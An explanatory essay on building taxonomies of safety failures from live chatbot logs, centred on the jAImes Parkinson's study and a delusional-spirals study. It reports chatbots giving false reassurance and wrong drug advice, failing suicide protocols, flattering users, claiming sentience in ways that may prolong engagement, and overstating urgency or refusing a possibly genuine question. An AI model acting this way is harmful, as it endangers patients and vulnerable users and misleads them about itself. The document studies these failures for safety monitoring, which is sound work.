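# Classifying safety failures found in live chatbot conversations

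## What counts as a failure in a live conversation, and what a taxonomy sorts

Hospitals, charities and companies that run chatbots usually keep a conversation log, a record of what users wrote and what the chatbot answered. These chatbots use large language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to text, and some of their answers could hurt a person who follows them. Classifying safety failures means finding such answers in the log, having qualified people judge them, and sorting the confirmed ones into failure classes, groups that share a defining feature such as a cause or a harm. A failure taxonomy is a set of these classes, with definitions and rules for assigning events to them. Such work on live systems is recent. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, followed a public German chatbot through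 its first 129 days. They searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no earlier prospective study that had monitored the safety of an unsupervised public chatbot for patients conversation by conversation.

### One event, six labels

In an invented case, a woman of seventy tells a health chatbot that she took her blood-pressure tablet at breakfast, forgot, and took another an hour later. She feels light-headed and asks what to do. The chatbot replies that a second tablet is harmless, that the light-headedness is probably nerves, and that she should carry on as normal. It doesn't ask which drug she takes or suggest that she call anyone. The right advice for her drug was to phone a pharmacist or doctor at once, and the operator had never loaded the drug's leaflet into the document store the chatbot draws its answers from.

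A reviewer can describe this one exchange in at least six ways.

| Axis | Label for this event | What a reviewer needs in order to assign it |
|---|---|---|
| User's situation | Accidental double dose, with a symptom | The user's message |
| System's behaviour | False reassurance, no question about the drug, no referral | The reply, and knowledge of the right answer |
| Cause | Leaflet missing, and the model filled the gap | Technical records of what the system retrieved |
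| Possible harm | Low blood pressure, a faint, a fall | Clinical judgement |
| Actual harm | Unknown | Contact with the user, or her health record |
| Severity | Serious by what could have happened, unknown by what did | A harm scale, and a decision about which harm to grade |

Each row groups the event with different cases. Sorting by situation puts it with medication mistakes and with conversations in which users asked the same thing and got good advice. Sorting by behaviour puts it with the case of the man whom a chatbot wrongly reassured about a mole. Sorting by cause puts it with every other question that fell outside the document store, including harmless ones about opening hours. The right grouping depends on who will use the labels. An engineer who has to repair the system needs to know the cause, while a clinician deciding what to review tonight needs to know the possible harm.

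One solution is to label each event on several axes. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI tools that clinicians use, but does not cover patients who consult consumer chatbots on their own. Its reviewers record a trigger, a mechanism, a clinical pathway and a corrective action. In one case, a model advised a doctor to refill methotrexate at 10 mg a day because that dose was on the patient's pill bottle, even though daily instead of weekly dosing is a well-known and sometimes fatal error with that drug. The trigger was an incomplete medication history, the mechanism was deference to a wrong outside source, the pathway was an inappropriate recommendation with potential for severe harm, and the corrective action included an automatic check on dosing frequency. The axes are not fully separate, because the "pathway" label combines the system's behaviour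 with the possible harm.

A flat list is quicker to apply but tends to mix the axes more. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) sorts failures from conversations with simulated users into ten categories. These include hallucination, where the agent fabricates information; replies slower than 25 seconds; and the simulated user stepping out of character, which is a fault in the test, not the agent. A slow, fabricated answer fits two categories, so if reviewers may give only one label, the totals will depend on which fault they rank first.

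The cause and the actual harm are the hardest labels to assign from a log. If the leaflet had been in the store and the model had ignored it, the woman would have read the same words on her screen, but the repair would be different. Lange and colleagues could investigate the cause because their logs kept database output alongside the replies. They could not find out what happened to users afterwards, because the conversations carried no direct identifiers. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, adds that in mental health two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and argues for linking transcripts, with consent, to health outcomes. Health records can show harm that logs cannot. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues that searched psychiatric notes and found 38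 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm. A taxonomy built on logs alone therefore sorts mostly by possible harm, even if its class names suggest actual harm.

### Safety failures and unhelpful answers

To call an answer a failure, a reviewer needs some idea of what the chatbot should have said instead. Mui and colleagues include a field for this on their intake form, "expected safe output", which can be advice, a request for clarification or a refusal. For the double dose, it would be a question about the drug and an instruction to call a pharmacist.

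Much of what went wrong in that exchange was therefore an omission. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive-care units, describes an older practice of classing omissions as "quality" problems and wrong actions as "safety" problems, and notes that the two are hard to separate. Applying this practice to chatbots would be a mistake. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* that a filter that inspects finished replies cannot catch a failure to ask about a concealed crisis, because there is no overtly harmful text to detect.

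A workable rule is to call an answer a safety failure if a user who relied on it could plausibly come to harm, and merely unhelpful if it would probably only waste their time or annoy them. The same technical fault can cause either. In the Parkinson's study, most of the conversations that automated triage (a first pass that picks out conversations for human review) rated only partly adequate involved gaps in the document store. These gaps typically left users without information such as the address of a local self-help group, but the woman with the double dose ran into the same sort of gap.

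User satisfaction is a poor guide to which side an answer falls on. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found some failure in 45 of 194 real conversations, most often a request that the model had misread, and users rated those conversations 3.02 on average, against 4.54 for the rest. These ratings are good evidence about unhelpfulness, but false reassurance is pleasant to receive, and the woman might well have given it the top rating.

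Overcaution is a harder case. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice to patients on how urgently to seek care, treats understating and overstating urgency as separate errors. Understatement may delay needed care, while overstatement sends people to crowded emergency departments. The paper cites a test in which ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated it in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. A taxonomy with a class only for understatement would miss the harm that overstatement can do to other patients.

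A safety-relevant event is anything in a conversation that might bear on a user's safety and so calls for review. Lange and colleagues defined these events in advance to include possible medical misinformation, expressions of distress or suicidality, technical faults affecting a medical answer, and suspected attempts to manipulate the system. Some of these events involve no error by the chatbot, as when a user mentions suicide and the chatbot responds correctly. A critical event is a safety-relevant event that expert review has confirmed as a serious failure of the system. Safety-relevant events can far outnumber critical ones. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered at least one automated safety alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call from the team. The pilot had excluded higher-risk users,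 so this result is weak evidence about a chatbot open to everyone.

### Messages, conversations, users

Suppose the woman wrote back twice and got the same reassurance each time, then returned the next day and got it again. That makes four bad messages, two bad conversations and one affected user. If the chatbot handled 12,000 messages that month, in 4,000 conversations with 1,000 users, the failure rate can correctly be given as 0.03% of messages, 0.05% of conversations or 0.1% of users. The rate usually rises as the unit grows, because a single bad message makes the whole conversation count as bad, though failures that cluster among a few heavy users have the opposite effect.

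This kind of clustering occurred in the Parkinson's study, where twelve of the 38 negative ratings came from just two very long conversations. A message in that study meant one user entry plus its reply. The 2,035 conversations contained 6,146 messages; 862 conversations had only one message, and the longest had 99. The study could not count users, because one person who returned five times could not be distinguished from five different people. The authors acknowledge that this also weakens their confidence intervals, which treat conversations as independent.

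The choice of unit also affects which failures a reviewer can see. Morrin objects that many mental-health tests grade only the last message, whereas some of the most worrying cases build up over days or weeks through replies that look tolerable individually. A single reply is enough to identify the failure in the case of a double dose, but when a chatbot gradually confirms a user's delusion, even the whole conversation may be too small a unit, and only a record of the same person across many sessions would show the pattern.

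### Measuring the screen and the reviewers

Nobody can read every conversation on a busy service, so operators use a screen to triage them. If ten of 1,000 conversations are critical and the screen flags 50, including eight of the ten, there are eight true positives (TP), 42 false positives (FP), two missed events, or false negatives (FN), and 948 true negatives (TN).

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the screen flags, $TP/(TP+FN)$, here 8/10 or 80%.
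- Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the screen passes, $TN/(TN+FP)$, here 948/990 or about 96%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that turn out to be real events, $TP/(TP+FP)$, here 8/50 or 16%.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two reviewers beyond what chance would produce, $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

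Almost any screen for rare events shows a gap like the one between the 16% and the 96%. In the Parkinson's study, 224 conversations entered human review, 45 went on to specialists, and the specialists confirmed five as critical. The predictive value is 2% if "flagged" means the 224 and 11% if it means the 45, so the figure means little unless we know which conversations count as flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the missed events are in conversations that nobody read. Lange and colleagues had neurologists examine 100 randomly chosen conversations that the triage had rated good, and four contained critical errors. They call this 4% a conditional false-negative rate. It is the share of passed conversations that were bad, $FN/(FN+TN)$, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the sensitivity.

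Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when reviewers label nearly everything harmless. Suppose two clinicians each mark ten of 100 conversations as critical, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 conversations, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less reassuring than 90% agreement.

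### What makes a taxonomy usable

A taxonomy needs to set the boundaries between its classes first, because they alone can change a headline number. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on healthcare administration, had 136 failed trials that were candidates for the hallucination class. It counted a trial as hallucination only if the record contained no support for what the agent entered. That strict rule kept 48 trials in the class and moved the other 88 to faulty clinical reasoning. A looser rule that counted all 136 would have made the number of hallucinations almost three times as high for the same agents.

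A taxonomy has coverage if every failure fits one of its categories. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* settled on ten categories after reviewing about 200 failures, when the last eight test runs had produced no new kinds of failure. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it shows only that the categories cover what those simulated users tried. *MonitrLLM* has a category for conversations that ended badly when neither the transcript nor the user's notes could explain why, which seems more honest than forcing them into a similar category.

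Narrower categories make agreement harder. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked language models to label errors in debates between AI agents. The models sometimes identified the broad categories but did poorly on the narrow ones, especially when a label required tracing a failure to a particular turn. Human reviewers may do better, but the published evidence can be limited. In Mui and colleagues' study, two clinicians agreed on all 20 labels they assigned across five illustrative cases. Mui and colleagues reported no kappa and say that reliability still needs testing.

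A class should also lead to a repair. Lange and colleagues attach a different remedy to each of their classes, so a gap in the documents leads to new documents, and a missed suicide warning leads to an audit of the emergency protocol. This favours sorting by cause. But the cause is also one of the labels that reviewers can least often identify from the transcript, and much of the disagreement between taxonomies comes from how their builders weigh a label's usefulness for repair against how often reviewers can identify it.

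### From patient safety to chatbot logs

Medicine has faced similar problems with classification. In the 1830s William Farr, the statistician who laid the groundwork for the modern classification of diseases, complained that doctors gave one disease three or four names and used each name for several diseases. In 2009 Sherman, Castro and colleagues set out a framework for the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*. They quoted Farr because they saw the same kind of confusion in existing patient-safety classifications, whose developers had worked from different models and defined the same concept in different ways. They defined a patient safety incident as any event or circumstance that harmed a patient unnecessarily or might have done so. Their ten top-level classes separate the type of incident from the patient's outcome and from the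 contributing factors, and one incident may belong to several types. They also distinguished a classification from a reporting system, which collects the data that the classification organises.

The idea of a near miss also comes from incident reporting, where its definition is disputed. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, describe a receptionist who issued a prescription for one tablet twice daily instead of once, which the pharmacist noticed and corrected. They put such rescues in a separate category from errors that went uncorrected but happened to do no harm. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, instead defines a near miss as an incident that never reached the patient. By that definition, a chatbot has hardly any near misses, because its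 reply reaches the user as soon as it appears unless a filter holds it back. If the woman's daughter is a nurse and overrules the chatbot, Cooper and colleagues would record a rescue, but only if somebody reported it, because the log would end with the bad advice.

Researchers build classes of chatbot failures in three ways. Some work from conversation logs and base the classes on failures that reviewers have found, because they think real users create situations no committee would anticipate. Others fix the classes in advance, from theory, policy or clinical knowledge. They argue that the gravest harms are already known and that counts are comparable only if the definitions stay the same during counting. A third group builds classes from benchmarks, simulated users or red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). They argue that dangerous situations are too rare and too harmful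 to wait for, and that developers should first encounter them where no patient can get hurt.

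## Deriving classes from clinically confirmed failures: the Parkinson's chatbot study

In their Parkinson's study, Lange and colleagues derived classes only from failures that specialist neurologists had confirmed, and their figures support this choice. Of the 45 suspicious conversations that reached the neurologists, 40 contained nothing critical, so classes built on unconfirmed flags would have described mostly false alarms. Automated rating also missed a failure, when a language model gave a good rating to a conversation in which the chatbot recommended an unsuitable drug for dementia. A bad recommendation can read as fluently as a sound one, so it takes a specialist to tell them apart. However, strict confirmation leaves very little material. The neurologists confirmed nine critical events, and the three classes come from only five of them.

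### The chatbot and its exclusions

The chatbot, jAImes, is free and open to the public in Germany. The Parkinson Stiftung, a non-profit foundation, commissioned it and runs it on its website. Ssaman Mardi's Berlin company smardis.tech built it under a paid contract. The study covers November 11, 2025 to March 20, 2026. It leaves out launch day because the developer revised the chatbot's standing instructions after the first users' comments. The instructions, models and documents then stayed the same for the rest of the study period, so all nine failures came from one version of the system.

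The chatbot uses two language models. The user writes to an advisory agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which conducts the conversation and applies the safety rules. For a medical question, the advisory agent sends a query to a store of 221 curated documents, including open-access papers, expert lectures and patient-education material. Search software finds and ranks relevant passages, and a database agent, Mistral Small 3.2, writes an answer under instructions to use only those passages. The advisory agent then rewrites the answer in plain language and adds safety messages. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, should keep the chatbot from inventing medical facts, but errors can enter at several points. The search may miss the right passage, the database agent may misread it, or the advisory agent may change its meaning while simplifying it. In about 8% of conversations,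 the system did not consult the documents.

The foundation offers jAImes for general information only, not for diagnosis, clinical decisions, dosing, treatment changes or emergency care. The standing instructions forbid the chatbot from interpreting symptoms as a diagnosis, recommending doses or suggesting changes of therapy, and require it to give a medical disclaimer regularly. They also include an emergency protocol for users who show signs of suicidality or acute deterioration. The chatbot should stop advising, respond supportively and direct the user to emergency services at once. Nobody monitored the conversations as they happened, so this protocol was the only safeguard for users in crisis.

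Frightened users were always likely to turn up. In its press release *Chancen durch Digitalisierung und KI* (March 25, 2026), Parkinson Stiftung promised information that would accompany people from the first diagnosis onwards. It presented jAImes as a reliable companion that gives direct, anonymous support around the clock when questions are urgent and very personal. A frightened person who reads this won't think of the chatbot as just a searchable leaflet, whatever uses are formally excluded. In the worst failure the study found, a user wrote about suicide shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis.

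### From 2,035 conversations to nine events

Lange and colleagues call their procedure CARE-LLM, short for Conversation-level AI Real-world Evaluation. It has four components, which they argue are the minimum: automated triage, expert review, a random check of what the triage passed, and a feedback loop that links each confirmed failure to a repair.

The triage ran once, after the observation window closed. Mistral Medium, a language model that played no part in answering users, assessed all 2,035 conversations using a fixed rubric. For each one, it listed the topics, wrote a short summary, noted gaps in the document store, rated the answers and recommended for or against human review, with a reason. It rated 1,803 conversations good, 224 partially adequate and eight inadequate. It separately flagged 212 conversations for human review.

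Expert review covered those 212 conversations and 28 in which users had left negative or mixed feedback. Sixteen were in both groups, so the total was 224. (The number of partially adequate ratings was also 224, but this is a coincidence and the two sets differ.) Lange read all 224 and set aside 179 as knowledge gaps without critical consequences. He sent the other 45 to his co-authors Tobias Binder and Thorsten Odorfer, neurologists with more than ten years' experience in movement disorders. They confirmed five as critical.

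The neurologists also checked a random sample of 100 conversations rated good, reading fifty each. They initially marked five as critical and confirmed four after discussing the borderline cases. Four percent of 1,803 would be about seventy conversations, with a wide margin of error. The four can't be added to the other five critical conversations to calculate a rate, because those five came from a targeted search for problems.

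The triage rated 232 conversations below good, but only 224 conversations of any rating went to review, so at least eight rated below good had no human reader. The random check could not catch them because it covered only conversations rated good. The number is small, but an operator who adopts CARE-LLM could easily avoid the problem by sending every conversation rated below good to review.

### The three classes and their repairs

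The team worked out its classes from the five events found through flags and feedback, then placed the four sampled events in them.

A knowledge boundary failure occurs when a question goes beyond what the system can retrieve and the model answers confidently instead of expressing uncertainty. A robustness failure occurs when the system proves susceptible to manipulative framing, suggestive prompts or hostile irony. An escalation failure occurs when the predefined emergency response breaks down after a user expresses suicidal thoughts or describes a comparable crisis.

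| Confirmed event | How the team found it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts about a current clinical trial and about where its lead investigator works | Flags and feedback | Knowledge boundary |
| Unsuitable recommendation of memantine for Parkinson's disease dementia | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
| Wrong statement of how long prolonged-release levodopa lasts | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
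| Recommendation of amantadine for tremor, for which it is not a first-line drug | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
| A levodopa/carbidopa preparation identified as selegiline, a different drug | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
| Content filter interrupts a conversation that resembles an attempt to bypass the safety rules | Flags and feedback | Robustness |
| Suicidal thoughts soon after diagnosis, with no crisis contacts or direct support in reply | Flags and feedback | Escalation |
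| Suicidal thoughts, with emergency contacts in reply but a response that departs from the protocol | Flags and feedback | Escalation |
| A second conversation of the same kind | Flags and feedback | Escalation |

Each class has its own repair. For knowledge boundary failures, the operator should add documents, make the system state its uncertainty, and require passages to match the question more closely before the system relies on them. For robustness failures, the operator should revise the safety instructions and test the system with hostile prompts. For escalation failures, the operator should audit the emergency protocol and test how it responds under real conditions. The evaluation does not cover the results of these repairs, apart from one re-test.

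That re-test used the conversation in which the emergency response had failed completely. The operator revised the crisis protocol at the first scheduled maintenance, on March 21 and 22, and when the team ran the conversation again, the protocol activated. Lange and colleagues claim only that this particular failure is gone. The operator also replaced the database agent and the model that indexes the documents during the same maintenance, so the result cannot be credited to the new protocol alone. The study did not assess whether the system answers the same question consistently, so a single success does not show how reliably the protocol activates. It also does not show whether the protocol would activate for a user who hints at suicide in other words. A better test would use many phrasings, several runs of each, and some harmless messages about sadness or death, because a protocol that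 cuts off every unhappy user has its own drawbacks. It should also include the two conversations with incomplete crisis responses, because the paper reports no re-test of either.

The team also reconsidered the chatbot's anonymity after this case, but kept it because anonymity makes people more willing to disclose things they find shameful and limits the personal data held. That choice is defensible, but it makes the automatic response more important, because no person can follow up with the user when that response fails.

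### Gap in the documents or plain error?

Five of the nine events are classed as knowledge boundary failures, but the label is doubtful for some of them. It requires that the question went beyond what the system could retrieve. The statement about prolonged-release levodopa may meet that condition, because the triage listed newer medicines among the gaps in the document store, including Crexont, a prolonged-release levodopa product.

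The confusion of levodopa/carbidopa with selegiline is harder to explain as a gap in the documents. Levodopa is the main treatment for Parkinson's, and it would be strange if 221 documents about the disease did not make clear what it is. Perhaps the user typed a brand name that appears in none of them, and the paper's label is right. But the search may equally have found a correct passage that one of the two models then misstated, which would be an error with no gap involved. The stored database output would often let reviewers tell these cases apart, but the paper does not report what the system retrieved in any of the four sampled conversations.

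The triage results weakly suggest that the documents did not obviously lack the needed information in these four conversations. Mistral Medium rated all four good, although it flagged gaps readily. It recorded gaps in 251 conversations, and 176 of the 224 partially adequate ratings came with a gap. If information had obviously been missing, it would probably have rated at least some of the four lower. This isn't decisive, since the triage may miss a gap that the chatbot fills smoothly.

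More documents and stricter thresholds help only when the right passage is missing. If the system has the passage but misstates it, the operator needs a check that compares the finished reply with its source. Lange and colleagues could use the logs they already hold to split the class into these two kinds of failure.

The memantine and amantadine cases might also be classed as breaches of scope, a class the taxonomy lacks. The chatbot's instructions forbid it to recommend changes to therapy. If its replies advised the user to take these drugs, it broke that rule, and would have done so even if the drug had been the right one. A reviewer sorting failures by cause might therefore prefer the new class. If the replies only described the drugs as usual treatments, the study's original class fits better.

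### What five events can support

The robustness class rests on one conversation, and it is not clear that the chatbot failed in it. A content filter interrupted the exchange in a pattern "consistent with" an attempt to bypass the safety rules. If the user was trying to manipulate the system, the interruption looks more like a working safeguard than susceptibility to manipulation. If the user was a patient with a real question, the failure was an unjustified refusal, and testing with hostile prompts is the wrong way to fix it. The class definition also mentions suggestive prompts and hostile irony, but the paper gives no separate example of either among its confirmed events. Robustness may well deserve a class in any taxonomy of chatbot failures because manipulation is a known weakness of language models, but that reason comes from general knowledge, not from this log.

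The escalation class is much better supported, with three conversations that all contained explicit suicidal thoughts, but it groups very different outcomes. Two of the users received emergency contacts and one received nothing. An operator ranking failures by possible harm would want to separate these cases, while an engineer repairing the protocol might reasonably keep them together. Whether the two replies that gave emergency contacts count as failures depends on the protocol. The neurologists judged them insufficiently aligned with it, but they might have passed under a protocol that asked only for a telephone number. A count of escalation failures on jAImes therefore can't be compared directly with a count from a chatbot whose protocol requires less.

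The three classes came only partly from the events themselves, though Lange and colleagues describe them as inductively derived. The team's advance definition of safety-relevant events named misinformation, suicidality and manipulation, which correspond closely to the classes. Reviewers who search for these things will tend to find them, and will be less likely to notice, say, a chatbot that gradually encourages a user to distrust her doctor. The team worked inductively mainly on the proposed causes and repairs. The advance definition doesn't make the classes wrong, but it weakens the claim that they came from the conversations alone.

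The four sampled events offer some independent evidence, because the team had not used them to build the classes. All four fitted the knowledge boundary class, which the team calls a partial external check. The team also concludes that the triage catches the right kinds of event and misses only a few per cent of cases. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the sampled events resemble the one found through flags and feedback only in fitting the same broad class. The earlier event concerned a trial and an investigator's employer, while all four sampled events concerned medicines. If the taxonomy had contained a class for wrong drug information, the random sample would have found four members and the flagged route none.

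The trial case is also odd because it is hard to see how naming the wrong employer for an investigator could injure anyone, although wrong facts about the trial itself might lead a patient to a bad decision. The user left negative feedback, so dissatisfaction may have brought the error to light. That makes the paper's claim that a study of user satisfaction would have detected none of its critical events seem too strong.

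The classes also reflect how jAImes works. A chatbot that answers only from its training has no retrieval coverage to exceed, and one without an emergency protocol cannot breach it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this when they contrast jAImes with five general-purpose chatbots audited by Tiller and colleagues, who rated about half of the answers problematic. They say that jAImes's failures are those that remain after a deliberately narrow design. They do not claim that the framework suits every field of medicine without further studies, and the same caution should apply to the classes.

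### The authors' replies to their critics

Lange and colleagues themselves raise the objection that their study is circular because it uses an untested procedure to judge an untested chatbot. They reply that CARE-LLM is a way of organising work, not a measuring instrument. Clinicians decide whether an event is critical, and the team drew the random sample because it did not assume that the triage was accurate. This reply succeeds for the nine individual events, because if a neurologist says that memantine was the wrong recommendation, it makes no difference how the conversation reached her.

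The evidence for the taxonomy is less convincing. The classes came from conversations selected by triage and feedback, so a kind of failure that never reached a clinician could not become a class. The random sample reduces this problem, but 100 conversations would often miss a kind of failure that occurs in one conversation in 200. The authors accept that finding no robustness or escalation failures in the sample does not show that the triage catches them all. The clinicians' verdicts are also a limited standard, because the neurologists had no training round and never rated the same conversations independently.

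The other obvious objection is that the study is not independent. Mardi, the developer, shares first authorship and has a direct financial interest in jAImes. The foundation's president, Jens Volkmann, is also an author. The team answers that operators are responsible for monitoring their systems, so they will inevitably take part, and that Binder and Odorfer made every verdict on critical events. Neither of those two has commercial, financial or governance ties to the company or the foundation. Mardi and Volkmann took no part in judging conversations or assigning classes.

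This arrangement protects the last step, but earlier steps determined what the neurologists saw. Mardi wrote both the triage rubric and the chatbot's instructions. Lange alone then cut the 224 conversations to 45, and he wasn't neutral either. According to idw's *Parkinson-Chatbot jAImes im Sicherheitstest* (2026), a press release on the study, he and Volkmann had the idea for jAImes, and he curates its knowledge base. He was therefore deciding which gaps in his own collection were harmless. The paper's declaration of interests lists his consulting and lecture fees but not this role. He may have been right about all 179 conversations he set aside, but the study reports no second reading of them.

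idw also identifies Volkmann as director of the Würzburg neurology clinic, the department where Binder and Odorfer work. Nothing suggests that he influenced them, and they did confirm nine embarrassing failures. Still, the foundation's president is their superior at the hospital, which the phrase "governance relationship" does not quite capture. Neurologists from another hospital could settle most of these doubts by re-reading at most 324 conversations, the 224 from the review and the 100 from the sample. The logs are not public, because the users' own words might identify them, so outsiders would need access under an agreement.

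jAImes went public without formal validation, and this is the hardest criticism to answer. For about six months before the launch, clinicians tested it informally, including by trying to bypass its safety rules, and an internal group of users tried it. None of this revealed the failures that the study later found. Lange and colleagues concede that more systematic testing might have caught some of them, that surveillance cannot replace validation, and that no later finding can undo the exposure of the suicidal user. In their defence, they point to the narrow scope, the lack of commercial motives, the openness about the use of AI and the review of the complete record. They leave it to regulators and ethics bodies to decide whether that was enough.

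The concession limits what the study can prove about live logs. Testers could have anticipated that a person might think of suicide after a grave diagnosis, and they might have found the failure before launch with a short list of crisis messages. The drug errors are a better reason to read real conversations, because they were scattered among ordinary questions and nobody had marked them as suspicious, nor had the automated triage. In the press release, Lange says that jAImes does not, as a rule, provide false medical information or dangerous recommendations. Ninety-six of the 100 sampled conversations are consistent with this, but a patient who reads that levodopa is selegiline has no way of knowing that her conversation is one of the four exceptions.

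## Deriving classes by reading large sets of transcripts

Lange and colleagues had only nine confirmed failures to sort into their three classes. Other researchers read transcripts in bulk and build classes from whatever seems to have gone wrong, without asking a specialist to confirm each case. They get far more cases but are less sure that each one is a real failure.

### Inductive coding, step by step

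Social scientists call this method inductive coding. A code is a label with a written rule for when it applies. Suppose a team reads fifty conversations from a health chatbot, including one with a woman who took her blood-pressure tablet twice. A reader writes "didn't ask which drug" beside her conversation, and "didn't ask the child's weight" and "didn't ask how long the pain had lasted" beside two others. Each note records a question the chatbot should have asked, so the team groups them under a draft code, "advice without a necessary question". It then writes a definition and adds an example of a reply that fits and one that only seems to fit, such as an answer about how to store tablets, which needs no question.

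Two members of the team then label a new batch separately. They disagree about a reply that gives the advice first and asks the question afterwards, so the team decides how to label it, writes the decision into the definition and labels again. The team keeps reading new conversations until it needs no new codes, a point researchers call saturation.

The classes depend partly on who reads the transcripts. A reader who cared more about tone might have filed the woman's conversation under false reassurance and never written the note about the question. Saturation also depends on whose conversations the team reads, because the team may find no new codes in fifty more chats from the same kind of user, then three in a single chat from a different kind.

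A team can label only a small sample of a large log by hand, so it uses an LLM judge for the rest. This is a language model that labels each message using the definitions and examples in its instructions. The team has to revise its definitions until the model can apply them too, and check the model's labels against human ones.

### The delusional-spirals inventory

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs grow over a long exchange, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. Their logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761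 conversations. One user came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another fell in love with a screenplay character the chatbot was playing. A third, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

Five members of the team began by reading the same three complete logs, the only ones they had at the time, so the earliest themes came from three users' conversations. The team drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28, keeping those that seemed worrying or turned up often. In three rounds, team members and an LLM labelled the same messages, and the team rewrote definitions where the labels differed.

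The codes are only partly inductive, because from the start the team also consulted the standard diagnostic criteria and two questionnaires that clinicians use to rate symptoms of psychosis, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale and the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. This was sensible, since "delusion" has a clinical meaning and a group of mostly computer scientists and psychologists might otherwise have applied the term too broadly. But readers tend to find what they are already looking for, which was also a drawback of defining events in advance in the Parkinson's study.

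| Category | Number of codes | What the codes mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 | The chatbot praises the user, restates the user's points, calls the user's ideas historic, says that others admire the user, or explains away contrary evidence |
| Relationship | 5 | Romantic or friendly attachment on either side, and the chatbot's claim to a unique bond |
| Delusional content | 8 | Claims that the chatbot is sentient, false claims about its abilities, mystical themes, impossible beliefs, and treatment of the chatbot as a person |
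| Harm | 8 | The user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and replies that assist, discourage or sympathise |
| Mental health | 2 | The user's isolation, or a diagnosis the user reports |

Ten codes describe what the user wrote and eighteen describe what the chatbot wrote. Some of the chatbot codes, such as discouraging self-harm, mark good replies, so an operator who wanted a failure taxonomy would still have to decide which codes, or sequences of codes, count as failures. A user message expressing suicidal thoughts followed by a reply that supplies a method would be an obvious candidate.

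To count as delusional, a message must endorse something impossible or wildly implausible and appear sincere, so fiction and common beliefs such as astrology don't count. The boundary for assisting self-harm is debatable from a safety point of view. It excludes, for example, a reply telling a user that nobody can force them to take their medication without a court order. That may be right for a self-harm code, since the context is missing, but the inventory has no code for advice about medication. For some of these users, stopping a drug could matter more than anything the chatbot said about consciousness.

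### How reliable the labels are

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, labelled the full log. It scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, using the three preceding messages as context. The team set the cut-off for a match at seven for most codes, and at nine for the harm codes and several others to reduce false alarms. A higher cut-off also misses more messages that do match. Researchers describing a pattern can accept that, but an operator looking for people in danger would probably set a lower cut-off for suicidal thoughts and read the extra false alarms.

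To check the labels, the team drew 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had marked and ten at random, making 560 in all. Three team members labelled each message. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which allows more than two raters), was 0.613. Gemini's agreement with the human majority was 0.566, which looks almost as good.

However, half of those messages were included because Gemini had picked them, so the randomly drawn half better reflects its performance on the whole log. On that half, kappa falls to 0.448. Gemini applied a code to 49 of the 280 random messages, and the human majority agreed with 19 of these. The humans also found six that Gemini had missed, which brings their total to 25, compared with Gemini's 49. If that ratio holds for the rest of the log, the published counts are on average about twice what human readers would have given.

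The error varies greatly from code to code. A majority of the three human raters upheld 13 of the 14 chatbot messages that Gemini marked as claiming sentience. The majority upheld four of the 13 marked as giving the user or the ideas grand significance, and the three raters did not unanimously uphold any of them. The majority upheld three of the ten marked as assisting self-harm and three of the ten marked as assisting violence.

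### Sycophancy, sentience and users in crisis

These differences should decide how much weight each finding gets. Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Most of it is mild. The most common code, positive affirmation, covers about 65% of chatbot messages for the average user and includes ordinary reassurance. The code for restating the user's points covers 36%, and counsellors learn to do the same thing. Telling users that their ideas have historic or cosmic importance is much more alarming when the user is prone to delusions of grandeur, but its 37.5% figure depends on the code that humans upheld in four of 13 cases.

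The evidence on claimed sentience is better. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness, and it did so in 21% of its messages to the average user. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to make such a claim. After a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After a claim of sentience, it was more than 50% longer. The claims may have kept people talking, but someone already absorbed in the relationship would both prompt more of them and stay longer. The logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

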